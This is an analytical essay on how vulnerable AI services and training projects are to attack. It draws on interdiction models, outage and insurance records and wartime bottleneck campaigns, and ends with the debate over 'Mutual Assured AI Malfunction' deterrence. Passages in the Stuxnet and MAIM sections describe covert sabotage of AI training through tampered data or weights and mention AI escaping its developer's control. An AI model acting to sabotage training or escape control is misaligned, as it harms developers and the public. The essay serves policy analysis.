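max over x in X of (min over y in Y(x) of c·y)

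Here x is an attack and X is the set of attacks within the attacker's means. Y(x) is the set of plans the operator can still carry out after attack x, y is one of those plans, and c·y is its cost, including a penalty for unmet demand.

The model assumes that the attacker knows the system perfectly. This is cautious, because a less informed attacker could only do less damage. It may also be realistic for some infrastructure. Brown and colleagues had teams of military officers study real systems using only public sources, and the sources often contained everything needed to plan a devastating attack.

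Assuming that attackers know the layout may be too pessimistic for an AI service that keeps it secret, though an insider would know much of it. In another model by the same researchers, a border patrol had an 11% chance of detecting an intruder who could see all its defences. With a hidden set of sensors and two surprise roadblocks, the chance rose to 60%, though the researchers expected intruders to learn about these measures eventually.

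### Three sites behind one login

Suppose a service has three sites with 50, 30 and 20 units of capacity, and every request must pass through a login system. Each loss removes one whole site or one copy of the login system, and any surviving copy can handle all users. The table shows how much capacity users can still reach after the worst combination of losses.

| Losses | One login copy | Two login copies | Three login copies |
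|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| one | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| two | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only one login copy, losing it stops everything, even though all three sites are still running. With two copies, the worst single loss is the largest site, but losing both copies still stops the service. With three copies, the worst two losses are the two larger sites, which leaves 20 units. A fourth copy would add nothing, because three losses can remove all the sites.

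With three login copies, two random losses leave 67 units on average, but the worst two losses leave only 20. Dividing the same total capacity equally among the three sites would raise the worst case to 33 units.

A ranked list of important components would be misleading here. With two login copies, the largest site is the most damaging one to lose on its own, but it isn't in the most damaging pair to lose together. Brown and colleagues criticise military lists of assets to defend for the same reason. They compare the problem to placing bomb-disposal trucks. A town with one truck would keep it in the centre, but a town with two would choose two other places.

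They tested this on an imaginary power grid with 69 lines, where the attacker could cut four and the defender could protect eight.

| Defence | Cost of the worst attack, per hour |
|---|---|
| none | about $915,000 |
| protect the four lines in that worst attack, then the best four others | about $538,000 |
| the best eight lines overall | about $421,000 |

The intuitive defence in the second row leaves the owner with 28% higher costs than the best defence, which protects only two of those four lines. To find the best defence, the analyst must add a first step in which the defender chooses what to protect, which makes the problem much harder to solve. In 2006, Brown and colleagues could solve it for this modest grid but not yet for a full-sized one.

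Protecting the right combination of components can make a system much more resilient. In one model of part of the US oil reserve, losing two components could stop all output from the undefended system. Once the defender protected a connected core, it took at least seven losses to cut output below half.

The method assumes that every strike succeeds, so it doesn't show whether an attack that is cheap to attempt would also be cheap to complete. It also doesn't estimate how likely an attack is, which the owner needs to know to decide how much protection to buy. Nobody seems to have published such a model of a real AI deployment, and a detailed one would be useful to attackers too.

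### Can a simple map find the weak points?

Network scientists have tried to assess these risks with less data by looking only at which nodes (points) in a network are linked. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two kinds of simulated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one kind, every node had roughly the same number of links. In the other, called scale-free, most nodes had few links and a few hubs had very many.

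Researchers removed nodes from two networks and measured the average length of the shortest route between the remaining nodes. In the scale-free network, removing 5% of the nodes at random made no difference, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled the average. In the other network, where links were distributed more evenly, it hardly mattered which nodes they removed.

They found the same pattern on a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect, while removing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled the length of the average route. However, each node was a whole network, such as an internet provider's, so an attacker would have to shut down about 155 of the world's best-connected networks, which would not be cheap. Even then, the first effect of the longer routes would be delay rather than an outage.

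In *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) object that engineers don't build networks of routers around central hubs. A router can handle only a certain amount of traffic, so it can have many slow links or a few fast ones. Long-distance links are expensive, so engineers gather traffic from many users at the edge of the network and carry it across the core on a few fast links. The routers with the most links are therefore at the edge, where losing one affects only local users.

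The core of Abilene, an American academic network, was a sparse mesh linking 11 cities, with no such hubs. Doyle and colleagues also designed several imaginary networks whose nodes had the same numbers of links but were connected differently. The one with central hubs could carry less than 1% as much traffic as the one modelled on Abilene, so a sensible engineer would not build it.

This objection is convincing for routers, but Albert and colleagues had mapped the links between whole networks. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* (2019) simulated attacks on three maps of that kind and on rewired versions of them, and found that even on these maps, the distribution of links alone did not determine how well the networks survived.

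The fragility may also reappear when the network is mapped by physical location. *The Revenge of Distance* (2003) describes preliminary analyses that treated cities as nodes and fibre connections as links, and these again showed that losing the hubs does disproportionate damage. Networks that otherwise look separate may run their cables through the same city.

Counting links leaves out most of what matters for an AI service. In the example with three sites, the largest and smallest sites have the same number of links to the login system, but losing the largest removes two and a half times as much capacity as losing the smallest.

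### Inspections and outage records

A red team visits a site and looks for weaknesses as an attacker would, usually at the owner's request. Gladstone AI's $30,000 estimate came from a similar visit. These visits can reveal problems that diagrams don't show, such as a door that doesn't lock. But each visit covers only one building on one day, and finding a way to damage the building doesn't show whether users would lose the service.

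*Securing the Stack* (2026), a report from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, states that red teams from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, have repeatedly found weaknesses in the systems that control industrial equipment, but the assessment it cites covers a single organisation. The think tank also reports that 61% of surveyed professionals call physical security a leading threat to data centres, up from 40% in 2024. The survey measures how worried they are, and that worry may have risen because of the news from the Gulf.

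Outage records are better evidence of accidental failures. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, surveys operators every year. In its 2025 analysis, about half reported an outage in the previous three years, and power problems were the most common cause of the serious ones. The survey relies on operators' own reports, and it counts data centre failures, which users of a well-designed service may never notice.

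These records also miss intruders who haven't yet done any damage. The American Security Project reports that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, spent ten months inside the systems of a small Massachusetts utility. Such intruders want to have access ready for a future conflict, so their intrusions don't appear in outage statistics. Companies also rarely report physical intrusions, because no general rule requires them to.

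An average cost for one data centre can be just as misleading when applied to a service with customers all over the world. *AI Meets Natural Hazard Risk* (Esparza, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of $8,851 for each minute of unplanned data-centre downtime. At that rate, the roughly 14.5-hour AWS outage of October 2025 would have cost $7.7 million. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, put the insured losses alone at $38 million to $581 million, roughly 5 to 75 times as much.

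### What insurers count

Insurers need to know how much they would pay if thousands of customers lost access to the same cloud provider at once. Their models record which provider and region each customer depends on, simulate an outage of a certain length, and apply the terms of each policy. Many policies have a waiting period of around 8 to 12 hours before they pay for lost business.

The waiting period has a large effect on how much insurers pay. Suppose 1,000 insured companies each lose $10,000 an hour, and their policies cover only losses after the first eight hours. A seven-hour outage costs the companies $70 million, and the insurers pay nothing. An outage of 14.5 hours, about as long as the one at AWS in October 2025, costs them $145 million, of which the insurers pay $65 million.

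Insured losses understate the harm from a cloud outage. In 2018, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the modelling firm AIR estimated that losing a leading cloud provider for three to six days would cost American businesses about $7 billion to $15 billion, of which insurance would cover only $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion. Those figures predate ChatGPT, so they leave out today's dependence on AI.

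The estimates are also very uncertain, even after the event. The top of CyberCube's range for the AWS outage is 15 times the bottom.

Deliberate attacks are even harder to model, partly because policies exclude some of them. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies in its market to exclude certain losses from state-backed attacks. An insurer could therefore expect to pay little for an attack that did enormous damage.

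### Which suppliers regulators watch

British and European regulators assess cloud companies mainly because banks depend on them. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. European authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical, based on how many firms rely on each one and how hard it would be to replace. In November 2025, they named 19 critical suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft but no specialist AI developers.

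In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then test whether it could keep its services running in severe but plausible scenarios, and report serious incidents to the regulators.

These registers show concentration that no single bank can see. If 200 banks each have a backup plan that relies on the same cloud, each plan may look sound by itself. But the rules cover services to financial firms, so a chatbot that millions of students and doctors use could fall outside them. Regulators also keep most of the test results confidential.

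American Security Project, a think tank, points out that no single US agency is responsible for assessing AI data centres, because they are not one of the country's 16 designated critical infrastructure sectors. FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, sets security and redundancy requirements, but only for systems that federal agencies use. The think tank wants the government to create a 17th sector and require operators to report incidents.

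### Mapping natural hazards

Esparza and colleagues compared the locations of 2,660 American data centres with government estimates of natural-hazard risk and with records of power cuts from 2014 to 2022. They looked for hot spots, which are high-risk areas surrounded by other high-risk areas.

| Hazard | Data centres in hot spots | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | 913 | 34% |
| Tornadoes | 793 | 30% |
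| Earthquakes | 765 | 29% |
| Frequent power cuts | 502 | 19% |

The shares overlap, since one site can be in several hot spots. They are also weak evidence about AI services. The study counts a small server hall and a gigawatt campus as one data centre each. Its risk scores estimate a whole community's expected losses and account for how well residents could cope, so they don't measure the danger to a reinforced building with its own generators. The hazard scores are for small districts, but the power-cut data are available only by county, and a large data centre may have a separate connection to the transmission grid.

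One result also looks like a mistake. Esparza and colleagues report that 765 data centres are in hot spots for earthquakes and power cuts combined, the same number as for earthquakes alone. The counts in the other four categories match too. Only 502 data centres are in hot spots for power cuts, so somebody probably copied the earthquake figures into the wrong table.

The study recommended 15 low-risk counties without data centres as sites for new ones, but it did not assess whether those counties had enough electricity or fibre to support one.

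### A model of whole countries

Clancy and Naugle assess countries instead of individual services. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects with five main inputs: accelerators, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. As a country's use of AI grows, it runs short of an input and invests in more, but the new supply takes time to arrive. The delay differs between inputs, so a country with plenty of accelerators may still have to wait for electricity. A country and its rival can each slow the other down by interfering with any of the inputs.

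The effect of an attack depends on whether it hits the scarcest input. Suppose a country has enough chips for 100 units of computing, water for 90 and electricity for 80. It can run 80 units. Losing 15 units' worth of chips would change nothing at first, but losing 15 units' worth of electricity would cut its computing to 65.

The model can't yet provide such numbers for a real country because it is a diagram, which Clancy and Naugle plan to turn into a simulation. They also leave out poisoned training data and tampering with the supply of accelerators.

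One proposal measures a country's power in AI by its total computing speed and number of frontier models, and its sovereignty by the share of that computing and those models that it controls itself. Neither measure of power would change during an outage that kept everyone from logging in. A country with all its computing on one domestic campus could score 100% on sovereignty and still lose all that computing in a single blackout.

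### Why the security levels don't help here

The best-known security scale for AI developers is from the American research organisation RAND. Its 2024 report on protecting model weights describes five levels, from defences against amateurs to defences against the most capable states. The levels measure how well a developer can prevent theft of its weights, but not whether its service would survive the loss of a site, a login system or a supplier.

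Some measures protect against both theft and outages, such as background checks and strict control over who can change the network. Others may reduce one risk but increase the other. Each extra copy of the weights, for example, makes the service easier to restore but gives thieves another copy to steal. A developer that kept its only copy in one heavily guarded building could be very well protected against theft and still lose its model in a fire.

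## What does the history of attacks on bottlenecks show?

Attacks on one supposedly indispensable part of an enemy's economy have usually achieved less than the attackers hoped, because the victims drew on stockpiles, found substitutes and made repairs. The clearest successes, the Allied campaigns against German oil and transport in 1944 and 1945, required thousands of aircraft returning to the same targets for months.

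### The industrial web

In the 1930s, instructors at the US Army's Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama taught that every industry in a modern economy depends on others, so bombing a few well-chosen targets would make the whole economy collapse. One of their examples was a flood in Pittsburgh that stopped production at a factory that made a small spring for propellers. Aircraft makers elsewhere in the country then couldn't finish their planes.

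The banker Ivan Bloch had reasoned similarly about trade in 1899. He expected a war between industrial countries to interrupt their imports and cause famine, and concluded that such a war had become impossible. *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy* (Harrison, 2020) recounts how the First World War proved him wrong, as countries under blockade adapted and fought on for years.

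In August 1941, four former instructors at the school wrote the first American plan for an air war against Germany. It listed 154 targets, 50 of them in the electricity supply. Ball bearings became a priority later. Almost every machine with moving parts contains bearings, and about half of Germany's ball and roller bearings came from factories around one town, Schweinfurt.

### Schweinfurt, 1943

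American bombers made two major raids on Schweinfurt in 1943, flying beyond the range of their escort fighters. The figures come from the US Strategic Bombing Survey, a government team that searched German factories and archives as the war ended. The survey's summary is in *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (Air University Press, 1987).

| Raid | Bombers | Lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
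| 17 August | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| 14 October | 228 | 62 | 27% |

Each bomber carried ten men, so the attackers lost up to 980 airmen in the two raids. The lost bombers were worth about $24 million at the time, or roughly $240,000 each. At October's rate of loss, four more raids would have left the attackers with 28% of their bombers. They did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

The August raid reduced output, which fell to 35% of its earlier level in September. But an official with unlimited priority for workers and materials used the pause to disperse the industry. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and manufacturers drew on large stocks. Many machine tools had survived inside the ruined factories. By autumn 1944, production had returned to its pre-raid level, and the survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production.

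Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, later claimed that arms production would have stopped within about four months if the Allies had hit all the ball-bearing factories repeatedly. Nobody can test this claim, and Harrison is wary of Speer's claims about bombing because their factual basis and Speer's motives are open to question. But the claim fits what happened to the oil industry a year later.

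### Why few goods are indispensable

The American economist Mancur Olson explained the disappointment in 1962. He argued that a good is rarely essential in all its uses, whereas planners had assumed that German industry needed a fixed quantity of ball bearings for everything it made. According to VoxEU, he noted that many German machines had ball bearings where plain bearings would have done, so factories could save the remaining ball bearings for the machines that needed them.

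Suppose a country makes 100 units of ball bearings a month, has 180 in stock, and needs 60 a month for uses that have no substitute. Bombing cuts production to 30. A planner who thinks every use is essential would expect a shortfall of 70 a month, which would use up the stock in 180 ÷ 70 ≈ 2.6 months. If the country switches all the other uses to plain bearings, the shortfall is 30 a month and the stock lasts 180 ÷ 30 = 6 months. If the factories recover before then, the attack never reduces the supply of weapons.

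Olson found the same pattern in British food. Before the Second World War, Britain imported more than three-quarters of its wheat and flour. By 1942, it was importing food at half the rate it had in the first months of the war, yet calories per person had hardly changed. People gave up some less essential foods and ate plenty of bread and potatoes, which the government didn't ration during the war.

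Olson thought such attacks still did harm, because somebody has to bear the cost of the substitutes. A British survey compared 21 heavily bombed German towns with 14 that had largely escaped. Total output in the bombed towns fell 13.7% short of what the comparison suggested, but war production fell only 6% short, so civilians bore most of the loss. Dispersing the factories also reduced output. German sources quoted by Harrison estimate that it eliminated up to half of the potential production of Messerschmitt fighters for several months.

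Substitution works best in a rich economy, where every good has many unimportant uses, and it works only if enough of the supply survives for the important uses.

### Oil and railways

German oil reached those limits in 1944. Germany had few oil wells and made nearly all its aviation fuel from coal in a small number of synthetic plants. These plants were already a substitute for imports, so Germany had little left to switch to. Their output fell from an average of 316,000 tons of fuel and other oil products a month before the attacks began in May to 17,000 tons in September.

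One attack on each plant would not have been enough. Leuna, the largest, was partly working again about ten days after the first raid, and after two of the July raids it restarted within three days. The Allies attacked it 22 times and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on it, about 50% more than they dropped in the entire ball-bearing campaign. From the first raid to the end of the war, Leuna's output averaged 9% of its capacity.

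Fuel stocks delayed the effect by about six months. By December, the German army didn't have enough fuel for its offensive in the Ardennes and counted on capturing Allied supplies. The raids also reduced the supply of explosives and synthetic rubber, because the oil plants made ingredients for both.

Harrison writes that the Allies did not carry out the repeated bombing that could have prevented repairs. This seems to conflict with the records of Leuna, though he may mean that the raids were too infrequent to keep the plants shut. He also reports that the British survey gave more weight to the bombing of railways, which stopped coal from reaching the plants and fuel from leaving them.

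The attack on transport did the most damage. German railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars a week in August 1944, 550,000 just before Christmas and 214,000 in early March 1945. Bombs also closed the main canals. Lorries had always carried less than 3% of commercial freight, so they couldn't replace the railways and canals.

Harrison's explanation is that transport made all the other substitutions possible. A factory that had lost one supplier could usually turn to another, but only if a train could bring the parts. A single broken bridge meant a detour. When the Allies broke connections almost everywhere at once, there were no detours left. (American submarines did much the same to Japan, whose industry depended on ships.)

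The British survey found that railway traffic collapsed in the 23 districts that the Allies had bombed but not in the other eight. This is good evidence that bombing stopped the trains. The evidence that the lack of trains then stopped the factories is weaker, because it consists of ten monthly figures from a country that was collapsing for several reasons.

These attacks required large forces. The Allies directed about 27% of their bombing effort against Germany at railways and waterways, and that campaign became possible only after long-range fighters had worn down the German air force. The Allies lost about 40,000 aircraft and 160,000 aircrew in the whole air offensive.

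A factory could be much easier to stop than an industry. A single raid in August 1944 knocked out the Opel truck plant at Brandenburg, which never recovered. But the survey found no indispensable industry that one attack had permanently stopped.

### The target the planners dropped

The Allies never mounted a campaign against German power stations, even though electricity was prominent in the 1941 plan. Later planners believed that Germany could make up for losses in one region by sending power from another.

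Records in the Air University Press volume show that Germany was short of electricity throughout the war, and the minutes of its planning committee show that officials feared the Allies would find out. Destroying 45 large power stations would have removed almost 40% of the country's generating capacity, and the survey concluded that this could have seriously damaged war production. That conclusion is only a prediction, and the survey also reports that Germany repaired its industries faster than the Allies had expected.

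The planners had therefore overrated ball bearings and underrated electricity, despite years of study. Outsiders trying to identify bottlenecks can make both kinds of mistake.

### Heavy water

Saboteurs can reach a target with far fewer people than a bomber force needs, but repairs have limited the effect of their attacks too. In 1942, Britain feared that Germany was building an atomic bomb. German physicists planned to use heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons, in their reactor. Their main source was a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway.

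| Attack | Human cost | Effect on supply |
|---|---|---|
| British airborne raid, November 1942 | 41 of the attackers died | none; they never reached the plant |
| Norwegian commandos, February 1943 | no deaths | production stopped for a few months |
| American bombing, November 1943 | more than 20 Norwegian civilians died | Germany gave up production there |
| Sinking of a ferry, February 1944 | 18 people died | Germany lost most of the heavy water it was moving |

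The commando raid disrupted the supply for only a few months, though it is famous as a cheap success. Ending the supply took four operations over 15 months, including a heavy bombing raid.

Heavy water was also less essential than it seemed. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had built a working reactor that used graphite instead. German physicists had rejected graphite after testing samples that were too impure. The German army had already concluded that a bomb couldn't be built in time to affect the war. The sabotage probably delayed the German reactor, but historians disagree about whether it had any greater effect.

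### Stuxnet and a spoiled training run

Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Natanz in Iran. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. Its cost is unknown, but the attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment and somewhere to test their code, so it can't have been cheap.

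*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares it with covert sabotage of AI training in arguing that the threat of sabotage could restrain a race between states. In the paper's scenario, insiders tamper with a model's data or weights, or hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished model performs poorly. The results of training runs vary somewhat even without sabotage, which would help to hide the cause.

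The comparison holds for concealment. Centrifuges often break, so Iranian engineers could at first blame ordinary faults, just as an AI developer might blame its own choices for a disappointing model. The damage can continue until the victim finds the cause, after which the attacker probably can't use the method again.

Stuxnet's results were modest, though. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months, and its total output of enriched uranium still rose in 2010. Estimates of the delay to its nuclear programme range from almost nothing to about two years.

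A developer who discovered sabotage early could recover faster than Iran did, because it could restore a clean checkpoint instead of replacing machines. Hidden tampering might waste only a few days of work if it began late in a run, but it could waste the whole run if it began at the start.

### Aircraft on the ground

Clancy and Naugle compare AI with air power. Training a model is like designing an aircraft, and running it is like flying one. Data centres are like airfields and carriers because they put a national capability where an enemy can find it. During the Cold War, states kept target lists of aircraft, airfields and missile silos. Clancy and Naugle think it plausible that states will similarly target data centres that train or run military AI, including through cyberattacks and supply chains.

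Ukraine's raid of 1 June 2025 shows how exposed parked aircraft can be. Ukraine launched 117 small drones from inside Russia at several air bases, which housed the bombers that fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine, Russia and American officials disagree about the results.

| Source | Claim |
|---|---|
| Ukraine | 41 aircraft hit, including 34% of the main cruise-missile carriers; about $7 billion of damage |
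| Unnamed American officials | about 20 aircraft hit, of which about 10 destroyed |
| Russia | aircraft damaged but not destroyed |

The drones reportedly cost up to about $1,000 each, or at most about $117,000 in total. Ukraine's damage claim is about 60,000 times that sum, but it is the highest estimate of the damage, and the drone total leaves out the cost of a year and a half of preparation by a state intelligence service.

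The raid permanently reduced Russia's scarce bomber fleet, because Russia no longer makes most of the bombers it lost. But Russia still had other bombers, and it could also attack with drones and with missiles launched from ships or the ground. Within a week of the raid, it fired dozens of cruise missiles at Ukraine.

An AI model should survive the destruction of its data centre better than an air force survives the destruction of its base, because a developer with a copy of the weights can run the model on any suitable chips that are free. The chips are more like bombers, since they are expensive and take time to replace. Unlike bombers, though, they can't be flown to safety when a warning comes.

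### Five cables or forty-nine

Hours after Britain declared war on Germany in August 1914, one British ship cut five German telegraph cables in the English Channel. The work took a few hours, and Germany couldn't repair the cables because the Royal Navy controlled the sea.

German messages still got through by radio and over the cables of neutral countries, but Britain could listen in on both, so Germany lost much of its secrecy. In 1917, British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Its publication helped to bring America into the war.

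The same kind of attack did much less damage to Britain. A government committee had estimated in 1911 that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate the country. German warships cut cables at two remote British stations in 1914, but Britain had other routes and restored the connections within weeks. Its ability to send repair ships helped as much as the number of cables.

### The same software on every machine

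*CyberInsecurity*, a 2003 report by the security expert Dan Geer and six colleagues, argued that a single flaw could disable most desktop computers at once because almost every one ran Microsoft Windows. In the same way, a disease that kills one plant in a field of identical plants can kill them all. The report recommended that governments and companies use a mixture of systems. Its publisher was a trade association that included Microsoft's rivals, which gave critics a reason to distrust it, but the argument doesn't depend on who published it.

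The effect of diversity among operating systems is less obvious than the farming comparison suggests. Suppose each operating system has a 10% chance per year of a flaw that stops every machine running it.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing every machine | Chance of losing half | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system everywhere | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Two independent systems, half the machines each | 1% | 18% | 10% |

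The average loss is the same, and the company with two systems has trouble nearly twice as often, but it is much less likely to lose everything. That is valuable for a hospital that can get through the day on half its computers, but not for one where every department needs both halves.

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was an accidental test of the argument. CrowdStrike, whose security software runs deep inside the operating system, sent a faulty update to its Windows customers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and restoring nearly all of them took about ten days. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

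The outage supports the idea that identical software fails all at once, since computers running Apple's or Linux systems were unaffected. But it shows that Geer and his colleagues were looking at the wrong market share, that of Windows. The outage hit 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. It did so much damage because airlines, hospitals and banks had chosen the same product and received the update at almost the same time.

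### When does an attack on a bottleneck work?

An attack does the most harm when the victim has no stocks or substitute and can't make repairs quickly, and when the attacker can strike again. The Allies' attacks on German oil plants succeeded because they kept bombing, even though Germany had about six months of fuel in reserve and workers could restart a bombed plant within days.

An attacker can keep a plant's availability low either by causing damage that takes a long time to repair or by attacking often. The availability formula for accidental failures also applies to attacks that stop a plant completely. If repairs take 10 days, an attacker has to succeed every 11 days to hold availability to 9%, so the plant runs for one day in 11. If a damaged building takes 180 days to repair, one success every 198 days is enough. If engineers can fix a software fault in four hours, the attacker has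 to succeed every 4 hours and 24 minutes, and each repair may remove the vulnerability that made the attack possible.

An inference service can stockpile almost no output. It can save a few common answers, but it can't prepare replies to questions nobody has asked yet, so users notice an outage immediately.

The other conditions rarely hold at the same time. A wrecked data centre can take many months to repair, but a large developer can usually serve people from other sites, use research chips or switch to a smaller model. A login system or control plane may have no substitute, but engineers have generally restored these within hours. To stop a large service for weeks, an attacker would need to disable either a part that has no substitute and is slow to repair, or several sites in quick succession. Even after Ukraine's three strikes on Yandex, the company's assistant, Alice, began to recover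 within about a day.

Training is almost the reverse. Customers can keep using the current model if its successor is late, so that model serves as a stock. Checkpoints preserve most of the work if a run is interrupted. But few other sites have enough closely connected chips to take over a very large synchronous run.

Suppose a training run needs 100 days on a developer's largest cluster, and an attack destroys the site after 60. If a recent checkpoint exists elsewhere, 40 days of work remain. That work would take 160 days on a cluster a quarter of the size, so the new model would arrive about four months late. Customers might not notice the delay until a rival released something better.

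## Would the threat of sabotage restrain an AI race?

The threat of sabotage might slow a race to build superintelligent AI, but it probably wouldn't stop one. A state can damage a rival's data centre fairly easily, but it would find it much harder to stop a project that has several data centres, copies of its work and the money to rebuild.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are more optimistic. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, they propose a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Their argument has five steps:

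1. A state can't tolerate a rival that is about to get superintelligence first.
2. It can observe the rival's project in time to act.
3. It can disable the project relatively easily, through hacking, covert sabotage or, as a last resort, missiles.
4. The rival can't protect the project well enough to prevent this.
5. Each state therefore holds back, or others stop it.

Critics dispute every step.

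### Would a state risk war over a rival's lead?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the threat of sabotage would restrain an AI race. They expect that a state with sole access to superintelligence could quickly invent new weapons, perhaps including some that neutralise nuclear arsenals, and that Russia would not rely on an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. The developer might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies. Any country leading the race could provoke the same fear. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed by the inventors of MAIM, asks how the United States would react if China were ahead.

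Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States' lead over China might be too small to justify a war. They put China only about six months behind in 2025, and think it could probably steal an American model's weights if it wanted to. In a reply below their essay, a commenter who is apparently one of the inventors of MAIM points out that a lead of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. If AI systems improve by 5% a month, a six-month lead makes the leader's systems about a third better (1.05^6 ≈ 1.34). If they double in ability every month, the same lead makes them 64 times better. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that kind of acceleration from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors.

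Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, doubts that there will be a sudden leap. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects many small steps that benefit some fields much sooner than others. Even a brilliant discovery has to be tested and manufactured before an army can use it. He writes that Chinese experts, by most accounts, also see the competition as gradual. But he accepts that leaders could act on a mistaken fear of a sudden leap.

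In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Without concrete evidence, leaders will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An obvious intelligence explosion could persuade them to risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, but by then they would have little time left to act.

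### Could anyone see the danger in time?

Deterrence needs a red line, a development that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. David Abecassis objects in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that developers can approach this line gradually. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours an international halt to frontier AI development.) If AI did 60% of a company's research one year, 75% the next and 90% the year after, a rival would struggle to justify an attack in any particular year, and the step from 90% to full automation might take only weeks.

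Spies would also struggle to measure progress. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its chips are computing. Abecassis notes that even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that a finished model can improve considerably with better tools. Wildeford and Delaney add that a project might hide underground or spread its work over many sites. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM assumes.

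Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't make a credible threat until it can monitor the red line, and it needs the inspections to do that. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something else its rival values, but that would be closer to blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons not to try. The power grid is also a much easier case, because everyone would notice a national blackout.

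They also say that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Abecassis cites others who think a recursion could go too fast for a rival to respond. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so neither view has been tested, and deterrence may depend on which is right.

Abecassis would move the red line back to something easier to see, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. This would give a state years of warning, but the state would have to threaten an attack over computers that might be doing nothing dangerous. That may make it harder to convince a rival that crossing the line would lead to war.

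### How much damage would be enough?

Hendrycks and Khoja give good reasons to think a state could damage an AI project. The project's chips are worth billions of dollars and sit in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. But blocking new chips would leave the existing ones running, and damage might not stop a project for long enough to matter.

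Abecassis expects that sabotage would mainly cause delay. Developers watch training closely and can return to a checkpoint if someone tampers with it. Malware that destroys hardware would have to spread across different kinds of machines under different operators, who could switch off the power once they noticed. Even Stuxnet destroyed only about 11% of the centrifuges at Natanz. Missiles would also have to hit enough of the hardware.

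Suppose a project would need ten more months to finish if it kept all its chips, and its speed is proportional to the number of chips it has. The table shows how long it would take if it lost some of them and never replaced them.

| Share of chips lost | Time to finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 11.2 months | about 5 weeks |
| 50% | 20 months | 10 months |
| 90% | 100 months | 90 months |

A rival six months behind would have to destroy at least 37.5% of the leader's chips to catch up, since the leader's 10 months of work would then take 16. Replacing the chips would sharply reduce the delay. If the leader lost half its chips but replaced them after three months, it would do a month and a half of work in those three months and finish about six weeks late. The attacker would then have to strike again, as the Allies did at Leuna.

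The table may underestimate the delay to a synchronous training run, which can't easily continue on chips scattered among the surviving sites. A recursion could be harder to stop. Its thousands of AI researchers would be copies of a model running inference, and separate copies can work in separate buildings. The project would still need a large cluster to train each new model, but an attack on that cluster would leave many of the AI researchers working.

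Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to trying to disable a country's whole AI industry, but a weaker one to trying to disable a single project, which may depend on a handful of giant sites.

Abecassis has also seen American and Chinese teams in tabletop exercises sabotage each other's AI projects. They commonly slowed each other down, but he has yet to see a team halt AI development, even with missile strikes. He admits that the sample is limited, and the results of such games depend on what the organisers assume an attack can do.

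Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state under threat would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose less dangerous methods. This claim is more plausible than the claim that others will stop the project, but it is also weaker. A few months' delay would be valuable if the two governments used it to negotiate, but much less so if they kept racing.

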